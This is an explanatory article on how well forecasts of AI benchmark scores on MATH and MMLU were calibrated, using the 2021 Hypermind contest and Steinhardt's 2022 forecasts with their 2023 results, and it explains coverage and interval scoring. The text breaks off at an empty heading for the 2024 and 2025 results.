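# Forecasts of AI benchmark scores: how often their stated intervals contained the result

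## What a forecast interval claims and how it is scored

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores are predictions of how well AI systems will do on a named test by a set date. Paid forecasters, online crowds, AI researchers and superforecasters (generalists with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments) have made them since 2021. Most gave a range along with their best guess. Many of the dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the ranges with the actual scores.

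A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Developers run their systems on it and report a score, usually the percentage of correct answers. Two benchmarks recur in the forecasts. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects. MATH, which researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2021, consists of 12,500 problems from high school competitions, and a system has to produce each answer instead of picking one from a list. Clark (2021) described MATH in his newsletter, *Import AI 240*, as a test that the AI models of the time could not solve.

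### From a test score to a distribution

Most of the forecasting questions concern the state of the art by a given date, meaning the best score that anyone has credibly reported for any system up to then. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had released MATH, ran a contest on these terms in 2021. He describes the quantity in *AI forecasting two years in* as the "highest credibly claimed benchmark accuracy by any ML system". A single system from one laboratory can raise it. It cannot fall unless a claim is withdrawn, so every later result should lie between the best score on the day of the forecast and 100%. Someone also has to decide, under the question's written rules, which claims count as credible. Forecasters call this decision the resolution.

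A single predicted score doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so organisers usually ask for a probability distribution over all possible scores. The forecaster's median is the score she thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below. She gives the result a 10% chance of falling below her 10th percentile and a 10% chance of exceeding her 90th, and her central 80% interval runs from one to the other. If that interval is 40 to 70, she gives the result an 80% chance of landing between those scores, a 10% chance of landing below 40 and a 10% chance of landing above 70. The stated probability, here 80%, is called the nominal level. "Forecast interval" covers what some writers call a credible interval, confidence interval or prediction interval.

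Some researchers ask forecasters directly for the two ends of the interval. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), surveyed chief financial officers about the coming year's return on the S&P 500 index of US shares. Each officer gave an expected return, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher. Other organisers have forecasters enter a whole probability curve through a website, whose software may limit how widely they can spread their probability.

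Once a result is known, its percentile shows where it fell in the forecast distribution. A result at the 97th percentile, for example, means that the forecaster gave only a 3% probability to anything higher. In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast scores for June 2023, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, both well inside the range he expected. The percentile is a better guide to the quality of a forecast than the gap between forecast and result. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that in 2021 professional forecasters expected a best MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. Their forecast would still have been reasonable if they had given a fair amount of probability to scores around 50%, but they gave very little, and the result fell in the far tail of their distribution.

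### Centre and width

An interval holds if the result lies inside it or on one of its ends. Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that hold, and it should be close to the nominal level, so about 80% of many 80% intervals should hold. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, recommends making intervals as narrow as possible while keeping their coverage close to the nominal level.

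Intervals can have low coverage because they are centred in the wrong place or because they are too narrow. Suppose the best scores on five tests are 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75. Forecaster A gave an 80% interval of 20 to 50 for each test. Only the 45 falls inside, and the other four scores are all above it. Her intervals were wide enough but too low, since an equally wide interval of 45 to 75 would have contained all five scores. Forecaster B gave an 80% interval of 57 to 63 for each test. It also contains only one score, the 60, but two of the others are below it and two are above. His intervals were centred correctly but were much too narrow.

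Both forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result 20% of the time, so their coverage is the same. The direction of their misses can distinguish them, but only over several results. If a forecaster gives an interval of 40 to 70 and the score is 82, that one miss doesn't show whether her interval was too low or too narrow.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, measured an interval's error and width separately. The error is the distance from the interval's midpoint to the true value, and the width is the distance between its ends. (Near a natural limit, such as a score of 100%, intervals tend to be lopsided and the median is a better centre than the midpoint.) They use an example to show why width matters. One person estimates that a house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000, another for $200,000 to $800,000, and it sells for $500,000. Both intervals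 contain the sale price and have the same midpoint, but only the first is of much use to a bidder. They suggest that many people would still prefer the narrow estimate if the house had sold for $525,000, just outside that interval.

### The interval score

Coverage on its own is easy to game. An interval of 0 to 100 contains every possible percentage score, and Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench* that a forecaster who always gives an infinitely wide interval achieves perfect coverage. Coverage that exactly matches the nominal level doesn't prove much either. A forecaster could reach 80% by answering eight questions in ten with 0 to 100 and the other two with intervals so narrow that they are bound to miss.

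The standard remedy is a score that counts width and misses together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for forecasts of COVID-19. Take a central interval from l to u with a nominal level of 1 − a, so that a is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/a) × (distance by which the result falls outside [l, u])

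and a lower score is better. For an 80% interval the multiplier 2/a is 10. An interval of 40 to 70 scores 30, its own width, if the result is 60. If the result is 82, it misses by 12 points and scores 30 + 10 × 12 = 150. An interval of 20 to 90 scores 70 either way.

| 80% interval | Result 60 | Result 74 | Result 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70 | 30 | 70 | 150 |
| 20 to 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

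The narrow interval scores better than the 20-to-90 interval unless the result falls more than four points outside the narrow one. The uninformative interval of 0 to 100 always scores 100.

The multiplier is set so that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what she believes, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. Suppose she raises the upper end of her 80% interval by one point. This adds one point to her penalty whatever the result, and removes ten if the result lies beyond the new end. The change therefore lowers her expected penalty as long as she thinks such a result has more than a 1-in-10 chance, so her best upper end is her 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at her 10th. For a 90% interval, which claims more confidence, the multiplier is 20, so the same miss adds twice as much to the penalty. Steinhardt notes that platforms typically pay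 professional forecasters under a proper scoring rule.

Bracher and colleagues also split the score into the width, the penalty for results below the interval and the penalty for results above it. Of the two forecasters with 20% coverage, Forecaster A averages 140, with 30 for width and 110 for results above her range. Forecaster B averages 62, with 6 for width and 28 each for results above and below his. He did much better than she did because his misses were mostly closer.

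Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently, and the rankings differ most when the result surprises everybody. Bracher and colleagues give the example of two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a tighter spread. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that a forecaster gave to the exact outcome, and it ranks the first forecast higher. The weighted interval score combines the interval scores at many nominal levels, and it ranks the second higher because that forecast's percentiles are generally closer to 190. Both rankings are valid, since the logarithmic score measures how plausible the forecaster thought the outcome was and the weighted interval score measures how far off she was.

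### One forecaster, or one outcome

Coverage can refer to two different counts. The first is how many of one forecaster's intervals for many outcomes contain the result. This directly tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Qin and Andriushchenko ran this test on 11 language models. Each gave 90% intervals for 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 79.1% coverage.

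In the second count, many forecasters give intervals for one outcome, so their successes and failures are correlated. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), which extended the CFO survey, found that none of the 280 CFOs who answered in the first quarter of 2008 gave an 80% interval that contained the market's return over the following year, a fall of 47.2%. This is weaker evidence of poor calibration than 280 independent misses would be, because 280 perfectly calibrated people with identical information would all give the same interval and would all miss together one year in five.

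Only repetition shows whether the fault persists. Ben-David and colleagues collected 13,346 forecasts, and about 36% of the intervals contained the result. If the forecasts were independent, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. They put it at 7.8 points, because the forecasts came from only 40 quarterly surveys whose one-year windows overlap. That is about the precision of 38 independent forecasts. Coverage of 36% is still far below 80%, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the 40 quarters, and the thousands of respondents add very little.

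Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, made both counts on the same data. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, for 75% ranges on four quantities at the end of the year. On average, 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the result, compared with the three expected from calibrated experts. Depending on the question, between 36% and 57% of the experts gave a range that contained the result. Even the per-person count is weaker evidence than it appears, because all four questions concerned one epidemic, and the researchers estimated the number of British infections by dividing deaths by the same fatality rate they used as the answer to the fourth question.

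A crowd forecast combines many forecasters' distributions into one. If the organiser averages the distributions, disagreement between forecasters widens the combined one, so the crowd's interval may contain the result when most of its members' intervals miss it. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers surveyed experts five times in spring 2020 about total US COVID-19 deaths by the end of that year. The pooled central predictions ran from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, well short of the 336,802 deaths recorded by the year's end. All five pooled 90% intervals still contained the recorded number because they were wide, with one reaching up to 1.7 million. The five intervals were forecasts of the same outcome, so they count as only one test.

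### What five results can prove

Benchmark forecasts rarely come in large numbers, so luck alone can change coverage considerably. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for five independent outcomes. The chance that all five intervals contain their outcomes is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance of exactly one miss is 41%, which leaves a 26% chance of two or more misses, meaning coverage of 60% or less. The chance of three or more misses is 6%.

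A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time, while an overconfident forecaster's might contain it only half the time. The chance of exactly two misses in five forecasts is 20% for the calibrated forecaster and 31% for the overconfident one, so that result is almost no evidence either way. Five hits out of five would be stronger evidence, since the overconfident forecaster would get that only 3% of the time. With twenty independent outcomes, the evidence can be clearer because a calibrated forecaster would have eight or more misses only about 3% of the time.

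All of this assumes that the results are independent, but benchmark scores seldom are. One strong new system can set the best score on several tests in the same week. If five results were so closely linked that their 80% intervals all held or all missed together, a calibrated forecaster would miss all five 20% of the time, compared with about once in 3,000 attempts if the results were independent.

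### How often people's intervals hold in other fields

It would not be unusual for benchmark forecasters' intervals to be too narrow. In the studies that McKenzie and colleagues review, people's 90% intervals typically contain the true answer between 30% and 60% of the time. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports a more recent experiment in which average coverage for 90% intervals was between 30% and 35%. Most of these results come from laboratory questions, about which participants may know very little.

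Experts and novices were about equally overconfident in a study by McKenzie and colleagues. They asked 92 students at UC San Diego and 43 information technology professionals 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry, so that each group was expert in one half and novice in the other. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

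The CFOs are the clearest case of forecasts that were centred well but had intervals that were too narrow. Boutros and colleagues found that from 2001 to 2017 the average forecast return and the average actual return were both 5.0%, yet only 31.5% of the 80% intervals contained the actual return. The average interval was 14.3 points wide, while one based on the market's own history would have been 40.6 points wide. After a miss, CFOs widened their next interval by only about two points, and by the ninth miss they no longer widened it.

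Some forecasters do better than this. On the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, economists compared the uncertainty that professional economic forecasters state with their later errors. The two match on average for horizons of less than a year, but not for longer ones. Forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest predicted scores from about ten months to almost four years ahead.

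## The 2021 commissioned forecasts and the results of June 2022

In 2021, Steinhardt's research group at UC Berkeley commissioned forecasts on six questions through Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. The foundation Open Philanthropy provided the money. Two questions were about the computing power that countries and organisations would use for AI, and the other four were each about the best score on a benchmark.

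The four benchmarks in the 2021 forecasts were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs that a system sorts into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. For CIFAR-10, the forecasters predicted robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a system still sorts correctly after an attacker has changed the pixels slightly to mislead it.

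The contest ran from August to the end of September 2021. For each benchmark, forecasters gave probability distributions for the score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's later post, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, repeats these dates for MATH.

### Small prizes and a capped curve

Each question had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, so the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast. Prizes for the first year were below that average. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and published his predictions, noted that the prizes for all six questions totaled $3,000 for 2022 and rose to $12,000 for 2025. If Hypermind split the 2022 money evenly among the questions, each had $500, or about $8 per participant.

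Steinhardt described the participants as professional forecasters. Lifland doubted that the label meant much, since as far as he could tell anyone could answer the questions. He also disliked the fixed prize pool, because forecasters who explained their reasoning were helping their rivals. The question pages had very little discussion.

Lifland's main complaint was that the interface limited how wide his forecasts could be. Participants entered each forecast as a probability curve, and Hypermind capped the curve's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, at a level that varied by question. He wrote in 2021, before the results came in, that he would have liked to make his forecasts substantially wider and that readers should mostly look at his medians.

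Steinhardt published the crowd's early forecasts on 18 August 2021 in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. He was surprised by how high they were. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the crowd's central forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. He had expected the test to stay hard for some time, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He assumed the forecasters were right and raised his expectations for the next four years of AI progress.

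His doubts were common in the field. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as more scale. At least one person told the researchers that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do. Lifland also thought the crowd was too optimistic, and he predicted slower progress on every question about its speed, including both language benchmarks.

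### Four results

The results for 30 June 2022 were as follows.

| Benchmark | Crowd median | Result | Result minus median (points) | Crowd's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Missed, result above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Missed, result above |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Held |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Held |

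Steinhardt counted two of the four results as outside the crowd's 90% intervals, and his charts support the count. They show the crowd's distribution for each benchmark, with a star marking the result. For MATH and MMLU the star is in the far tail, and he described the 2022 results the same way a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*. For the other two benchmarks the star is somewhat off to one side, but still where the crowd had placed appreciable probability. He did not state the endpoints of the intervals, so the size of each miss can be measured only from the median.

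Coverage was therefore 50%, against a nominal 90%. A calibrated forecaster with four independent 90% intervals would have two or more misses 5.2% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so their results were probably correlated. If both intervals always contained their results or both missed, the chance of two or more misses would be about 11%.

The two scores came from different systems. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, reported the MMLU score for its Chinchilla model about three months before Google reported the MATH score. To that extent the misses were separate events, even if the same wave of investment in language models led to both.

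Both misses were on the high side, which suggests that the intervals were centred too low, but four results can't establish this. Two misses fall on the same side half the time by chance, and at least three results out of four land above an accurate median 31% of the time. The distance between the MATH result and the forecast is better evidence for a centre that was too low.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than the crowd expected. The result was 3.8 points below the forecast but inside the 90% interval. Steinhardt found the slower progress somewhat worrying because he regarded robustness as a safety property and the other three benchmarks as measures of capability. The shortfall is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it does show that the crowd had not set every forecast too low.

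### A score published on the last day

The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google built by further training PaLM, its large general-purpose language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva writes out its working before it gives an answer. For the 50.3% score, Google's researchers had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common final answer.

Google released the score on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt heard that the timing was pure coincidence. Google's researchers listed 6.9% as the best previously published score, the same figure the forecasters had started from in 2021. If that is right, the question would have resolved to 6.9% had it closed one day earlier, and the crowd's median would have been almost six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

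If the score had been released on 1 July, it would have counted towards the next question, for June 2023, and would still have been far above the crowd's median of 21%. The score of 50.3% was already close to the crowd's median for 2025, so progress that the crowd had expected to take four years took less than one.

The timing affects how much can be concluded from the single result. The best score on a new benchmark can stay unchanged for months and then rise by more than 40 points in a day, when a laboratory with a large model decides to work on it. Someone forecasting MATH for June 2022 had to judge both how good the systems would be and whether a well-funded team would have tried the test and published by then. A sensible distribution might have had two peaks, one near 7% in case nobody made a serious attempt and a lower, wider one at higher scores in case somebody did. Its median could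 have been near 12% while it still gave a score of 50% a reasonable chance.

### The size of the MATH miss

A gap of 38 percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing where the scores started. A six-point gain nearly doubles a score of 7% but is a modest improvement on a score near 50%. Log-odds correct for this. The odds of a score p (written as a fraction) are p / (1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower scores have negative log-odds.

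| | MATH score | Odds | Log-odds | Rise since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, 2021 | 6.9% | 0.07 | −2.60 | |
| Crowd median for June 2022 | 12.7% | 0.15 | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| Crowd median for June 2023 | 21% | 0.27 | −1.32 | 1.28 |
| Crowd median for June 2024 | 31% | 0.45 | −0.80 | 1.80 |
| Crowd median for June 2025 | 52% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 2.68 |
| Result, June 2022 | 50.3% | 1.01 | 0.01 | 2.61 |

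The crowd expected the log-odds of a correct answer to rise by 0.67 by June 2022, but the actual rise was 2.61, almost four times as much. The crowd had therefore expected the ratio of right to wrong answers to roughly double, and it grew nearly fourteenfold.

In log-odds, the crowd's medians implied close to steady progress until the final year, with expected yearly gains of 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88. In 2021 Steinhardt read the medians as a forecast of accelerating progress because the expected yearly gain in points grew from about 6 in the first year to 21 in the last.

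The same calculation for MMLU starts from 49.8%, the best score Lifland recorded in 2021. The crowd's median implied a rise of 0.29 in log-odds, and the actual rise was 0.74, about two and a half times as much. The MMLU forecast was too low by a smaller factor, and the result was nearer to the range the crowd thought plausible.

### Did the tool make the intervals too narrow?

Steinhardt suggested Hypermind's cap on the standard deviation as a possible excuse, since it could have made the crowd's intervals narrower than its members wanted. Lifland thought the caps were arbitrary and made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. Beside his MMLU forecast he had written, "Why is the max SD so low???"

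After the results came out, he estimated how much the cap had mattered. For MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that a looser cap would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's too. For MATH, he had not used all the width Hypermind allowed. He would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves into one forecast, but he was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

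Rough arithmetic suggests why the two cases differ. If the crowd's forecasts had been normal distributions centred on its medians, the 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result of 67.5% with a standard deviation of a little over six points. That isn't wide for a test on which the best score was around 50%. For MATH, the standard deviation would have had to be about 23 points. A normal distribution that wide, centred on the median of 12.7%, puts 29% of its probability on scores below zero, which are impossible. Raising the cap would therefore have done little for MATH unless the distribution was also lopsided or had a second peak.

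If a looser cap would have let the MMLU interval contain the result, the crowd would have missed only one result in four. A calibrated forecaster who gives four 90% intervals misses at least once 34% of the time, so that count alone would be little reason to think the crowd was overconfident. The evidence of overconfidence would then come almost entirely from MATH.

Lifland's record elsewhere suggests that the cap was not the only reason for his narrow intervals. His *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reviews his results on Metaculus, a forecasting site that lets people build a distribution from several curves. His yes-or-no predictions held up well, even when he was almost certain. On numerical questions, too many results fell in the parts of his distributions that he had thought least likely, and he concluded that his tails were on average too short. He advised forecasters to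 add a wide curve with a small weight to allow for things they had not thought of.

### Were the forecasters poor?

The prizes were small, and Steinhardt considered whether people hadn't tried hard or the best forecasters had stayed away. Many participants may also have been more used to geopolitical questions. He later wrote that the Hypermind forecasters seemed, in retrospect, either not to be especially good at AI questions or not to have made much effort.

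Lifland was a strong forecaster. By mid-2022 he ranked ninth overall on Metaculus and first on INFER, another forecasting site. Steinhardt called him a superforecaster, though Lifland said he didn't officially have that title. His forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far off, but he still finished 70th out of 146 in the 2022 ranking, slightly above the middle, so the typical entrant can't have done much better.

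Steinhardt wrote that the 50.3% result was even more of an outlier on Lifland's MATH forecast than on the crowd's, but he had copied the chart for a different question. Lifland supplied the correct chart, said it was "not really more flattering", and called his own prediction quite poor.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety Forecasting, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Its members used Elicit, a tool that did not limit the shape of the distribution. They gave roughly a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, which Minerva reached about four years earlier.

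Steinhardt reported a percentile only for 2026, so how badly this forecast missed for June 2022 has to be inferred. The best score can't fall, so the group's chance of more than 50.3% by June 2022 was at most the 25% implied for 2026. If that 25% were spread evenly over the five years from 2021 to 2026, about 5% would belong to the first year, which would put the result at the upper end of a 90% interval. Scores usually climb over time, which would push more of the probability into the later years and the result further into the tail. Steinhardt presumed that the result was significantly further into the tail for 2022 than for 2026, which is reasonable.

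The comparison with the Hypermind crowd is more striking. The crowd's median for 2025 was 52%, so it gave about even odds to a score above 50% by then. Samotsvety gave about one chance in four to a similar score a year later. The better-paid group, with a free choice of distribution, was more pessimistic than the crowd and so further from what happened. Lifland had been more pessimistic than the crowd as well. (He and Samotsvety are not fully independent witnesses, as he competed on INFER as a member of the group.)

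Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd, because he had found the crowd's forecasts surprisingly high and believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because researchers had registered no forecasts that anyone could check. Steinhardt acknowledged this and invited them to register some for the following year.

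Both checks on skill produced lower forecasts than the crowd's, so there is little evidence that better forecasters would have predicted the MATH result. A forecaster with a different method might still have done better.

### What the forecasters overlooked

Lifland said he made two mistakes in forecasting both language benchmarks. He underestimated how many easy improvements were available after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, drew a surge of interest to the field. He also gave too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks had risen in the past. His example was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which AI systems passed human performance in about a year and a half.

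The AI researcher Owain Evans also pointed to a similar precedent. On LAMBADA, a test in which a system predicts the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, nearly the same jump as on MATH. Evans added that very few people had tried MATH when the forecasters made their predictions. The published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without techniques such as having the model write out its reasoning or taking the most common of many answers, both of which Minerva used. He thought the forecasts should therefore have been wider, giving even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance. He acknowledged that he was saying this in hindsight.

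Evans's argument is mainly about the width of the forecast interval. A low score on a test that few teams have attempted is poor evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve, so the upper tail should be long even if the median is low. Lifland's mistakes have more to do with the median, since someone who expected many easy improvements would have raised it too. The MATH result is consistent with either explanation.

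In a talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. One reader suggested to Lifland that human-level AI should also be expected sooner, since all the forecasts seemed to have been wrong in the same direction. Lifland was cautious, pointing to an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus that had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters there expected more progress than occurred. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to strongly outweigh that finding.

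He still changed some forecasts substantially. For example, he moved his median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, from 2047 to 2033.

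## Revised forecasts in 2022 and the results from June 2023

Steinhardt had invited researchers to make forecasts, and he published his own on 17 July 2022. He forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores as of 30 June 2023, after spending an hour working through the evidence with his research group. Metaculus had also opened questions on the two scores in July 2022, using Hypermind's rules. Hypermind's forecasters could revise their predictions until 14 August 2022.

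The best scores on the day were 69.6% for MATH and 86.4% for MMLU.

| Forecaster, mid-July 2022 | MATH median | Result minus median (points) | MMLU median | Result minus median (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | −4.4 | Close to Steinhardt's | |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |

Steinhardt's central 80% interval for MATH ran from 55% to 90%, and his central 50% interval for MMLU ran from 77% to 89%. Both intervals contained the result, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd expected slightly more progress than he did, which helped its forecast more on MMLU than it hurt on MATH. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranked the crowd just ahead of himself and Hypermind last.

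On MATH, the Hypermind crowd's distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, so he rated the crowd's forecast above his own. The MMLU result was far outside the crowd's distribution for the second year in a row.

### How Steinhardt built his forecasts

Steinhardt used several methods to forecast the best MATH score. The score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would have reached 85% by June 2023 at that rate. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after an early jump, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise 60% as fast, which gave 71%. He also counted how often laboratories published record-setting language models, and put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%.

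His most detailed method was to list possible improvements to Minerva, the Google model that had scored 50.3%, and guess how many points each would add. The largest was a change to how Minerva chose its final answer, which was the most common one among its many attempts at a problem. A smaller version of the model produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, about 25 percentage points more than the share on which its most common answer was correct. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore add as many as 25 points.

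A year later he reviewed the list. OpenAI researchers had set the new record with a version of GPT-4, the company's large general model, that they had trained further on mathematics.

| Possible source of improvement | Steinhardt's estimate in July 2022 (points) | His account of what happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among many attempts | 8, up to 25 | A method worth about 10 points appeared but did not count |
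| More mathematical training data | About 5 | GPT-4's fine-tuning used less than Minerva's: −1 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | +8 |
| A model trained on enough text for its size | 4, though he thought it unlikely | +4 |
| A larger model | About 2 | +5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | +2 |

Steinhardt's estimates of how much each change contributed add up to 18 points, and the actual rise from Minerva's score was 19.3. The estimates are guesses, because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. He inferred the largest, for written-out reasoning, from one training step. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write many solutions, kept the ones with correct answers and trained it on those. They did this to make solutions easier to check line by line, not to improve the model. A similar technique had raised another model's score on an easier mathematics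 test from 74% to 82%, and Steinhardt assumed that it had done about as much here.

He called his reasoning good but not great. He had found most of the right sources but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He also hadn't considered that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respect, as when GPT-4 set the record with less mathematical training than its predecessor.

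Most of the listed improvements happened, although he had expected only some of them. The result was still below his median because the improvement in the top row of the table did not count. The OpenAI researchers found a better way of choosing among attempts, but they had trained it on data that the contest's rules did not allow. Those ten points would have brought the score close to 80%, near his 70th percentile, so his interval would have contained the result under either ruling. He also settled ambiguous cases himself, an arrangement he had called "a bit sketchy" when he published the forecast.

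For MMLU he started from a hypothetical model that matched the better of Chinchilla and Minerva in every subject. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects among the test's 57. The combined model would gain 6.7 points over the record and score 74.2%. He thought there was a 65% chance that someone would combine their advantages within the year. Further improvements might add five points, bringing the score to about 79%. If the past trend continued at three-quarters of its pace, the gain would instead be 10.8 points, for a score of 85%. He settled on 83%, then lowered it to 82% because there might be no new record-setting model.

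Steinhardt reached 85% by adding the trend to the hypothetical 74.2%. Adding the same gain to the published record would have given 78.3%. The trend already included progress of the kind made by combining two models, so he probably counted some of it twice. Starting from the higher score, even if it was a mistake, brought his forecast closer to the result.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five worked examples in its prompt. It did not write out its reasoning or look anything up, both of which Steinhardt had listed as possible improvements. The gain came mainly from scale, as he had expected, though he slightly underestimated it. He noted that several known techniques would probably have raised the score, but no one had formally reported MMLU results for them. The question asked only for the best reported score, so they could not affect the outcome.

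### Hypermind's second miss on MMLU

Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% implied a rise of only five points in a year. In log-odds, the forecast gain was 0.24 and the actual gain was 1.12, between four and five times as much. The crowd had underestimated the gain on MATH by a similar factor the year before, though the MATH score had started much lower.

Steinhardt wrote publicly in July that 72.5% seemed too low, because combining Chinchilla's and Minerva's strengths would already beat it. Forecasters could still change their forecasts for another four weeks. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% in October 2022, about two months after forecasts closed.

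One participant in the Hypermind contest thought its traders were less informed than forecasters elsewhere. He also suspected that the website drew uninformed people towards low forecasts because, as he remembered it, the site displayed the current best score. He stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did and had a duty to keep it secret.

Another reader wondered whether the crowd's distribution still included 2021 forecasts that people had never updated, which would have pulled it down. These can't explain much of the miss if forecasters updated their MATH and MMLU forecasts at similar rates. The crowd's median for MATH in June 2023 rose from 21% in 2021 to 64.1% by July 2022, so most of the weight on that question had moved. But the MATH forecast failed very publicly when Minerva's score came out. The score's implications for MMLU were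 easier to overlook because they lay in the results for a third of the subjects, so some forecasters may have updated their MATH forecast but not their MMLU forecast.

The miss also looks avoidable because the Metaculus median was about ten points higher than Hypermind's, under the same rules and for the same date. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* described the 2022 result as "significantly outside forecasters' prediction intervals".

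Three of Hypermind's four forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022 and 2023 had missed, all of them too low. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss three or more of its four 90% intervals about once in 270 attempts. They were not independent, but the crowd had seen the 2022 results before it made the forecast that missed in 2023, so that miss is hard to attribute to the same bad luck.

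### How much two good forecasts show

A calibrated forecaster's two 80% intervals will both contain the result 64% of the time. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the result only half the time will still get both right 25% of the time. Steinhardt's two successes are therefore modest evidence of good calibration, about 2.6 times as likely from the first forecaster as from the second. He acknowledged that he had only two results.

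Even that factor is too high, because GPT-4 set both records. If OpenAI had kept it secret for another four months, both scores would probably have been lower. In the extreme case, where the two intervals always either both contain their results or both miss, the factor falls to 1.6.

Steinhardt's forecasts were not independent of the Metaculus crowd's. His first estimate for MATH had a median of 71%, and he raised it to 73% after seeing that the crowd's median was 74%. If he had not changed it, the result would have fallen at about his 47th percentile. He did not adjust his MMLU forecast because it already seemed close to the crowd's.

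Metaculus' later forecasts are also a poor basis for judging it. Near the close, the crowd's quartiles for MMLU were 85.59% and 87.92% in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. The median of 86.61% was almost exactly right, but by then OpenAI had published GPT-4's score and the crowd was mostly reporting it. MATH was less settled, and the last quartiles in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* were 70.71% and 79.53%, just above the result of 69.6%. Forecasters may have been unsure whether the higher OpenAI score, which involved disallowed training data, would count.

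Metaculus also scores its crowd over the whole life of a question, with zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. The crowd scored 49.4 for MMLU and only 7.1 for MATH. Its MATH forecast was close to the result in July 2022 and at the end, but over the year it gave the actual score little more probability than an even spread would have.

### The June 2024 and June 2025 results

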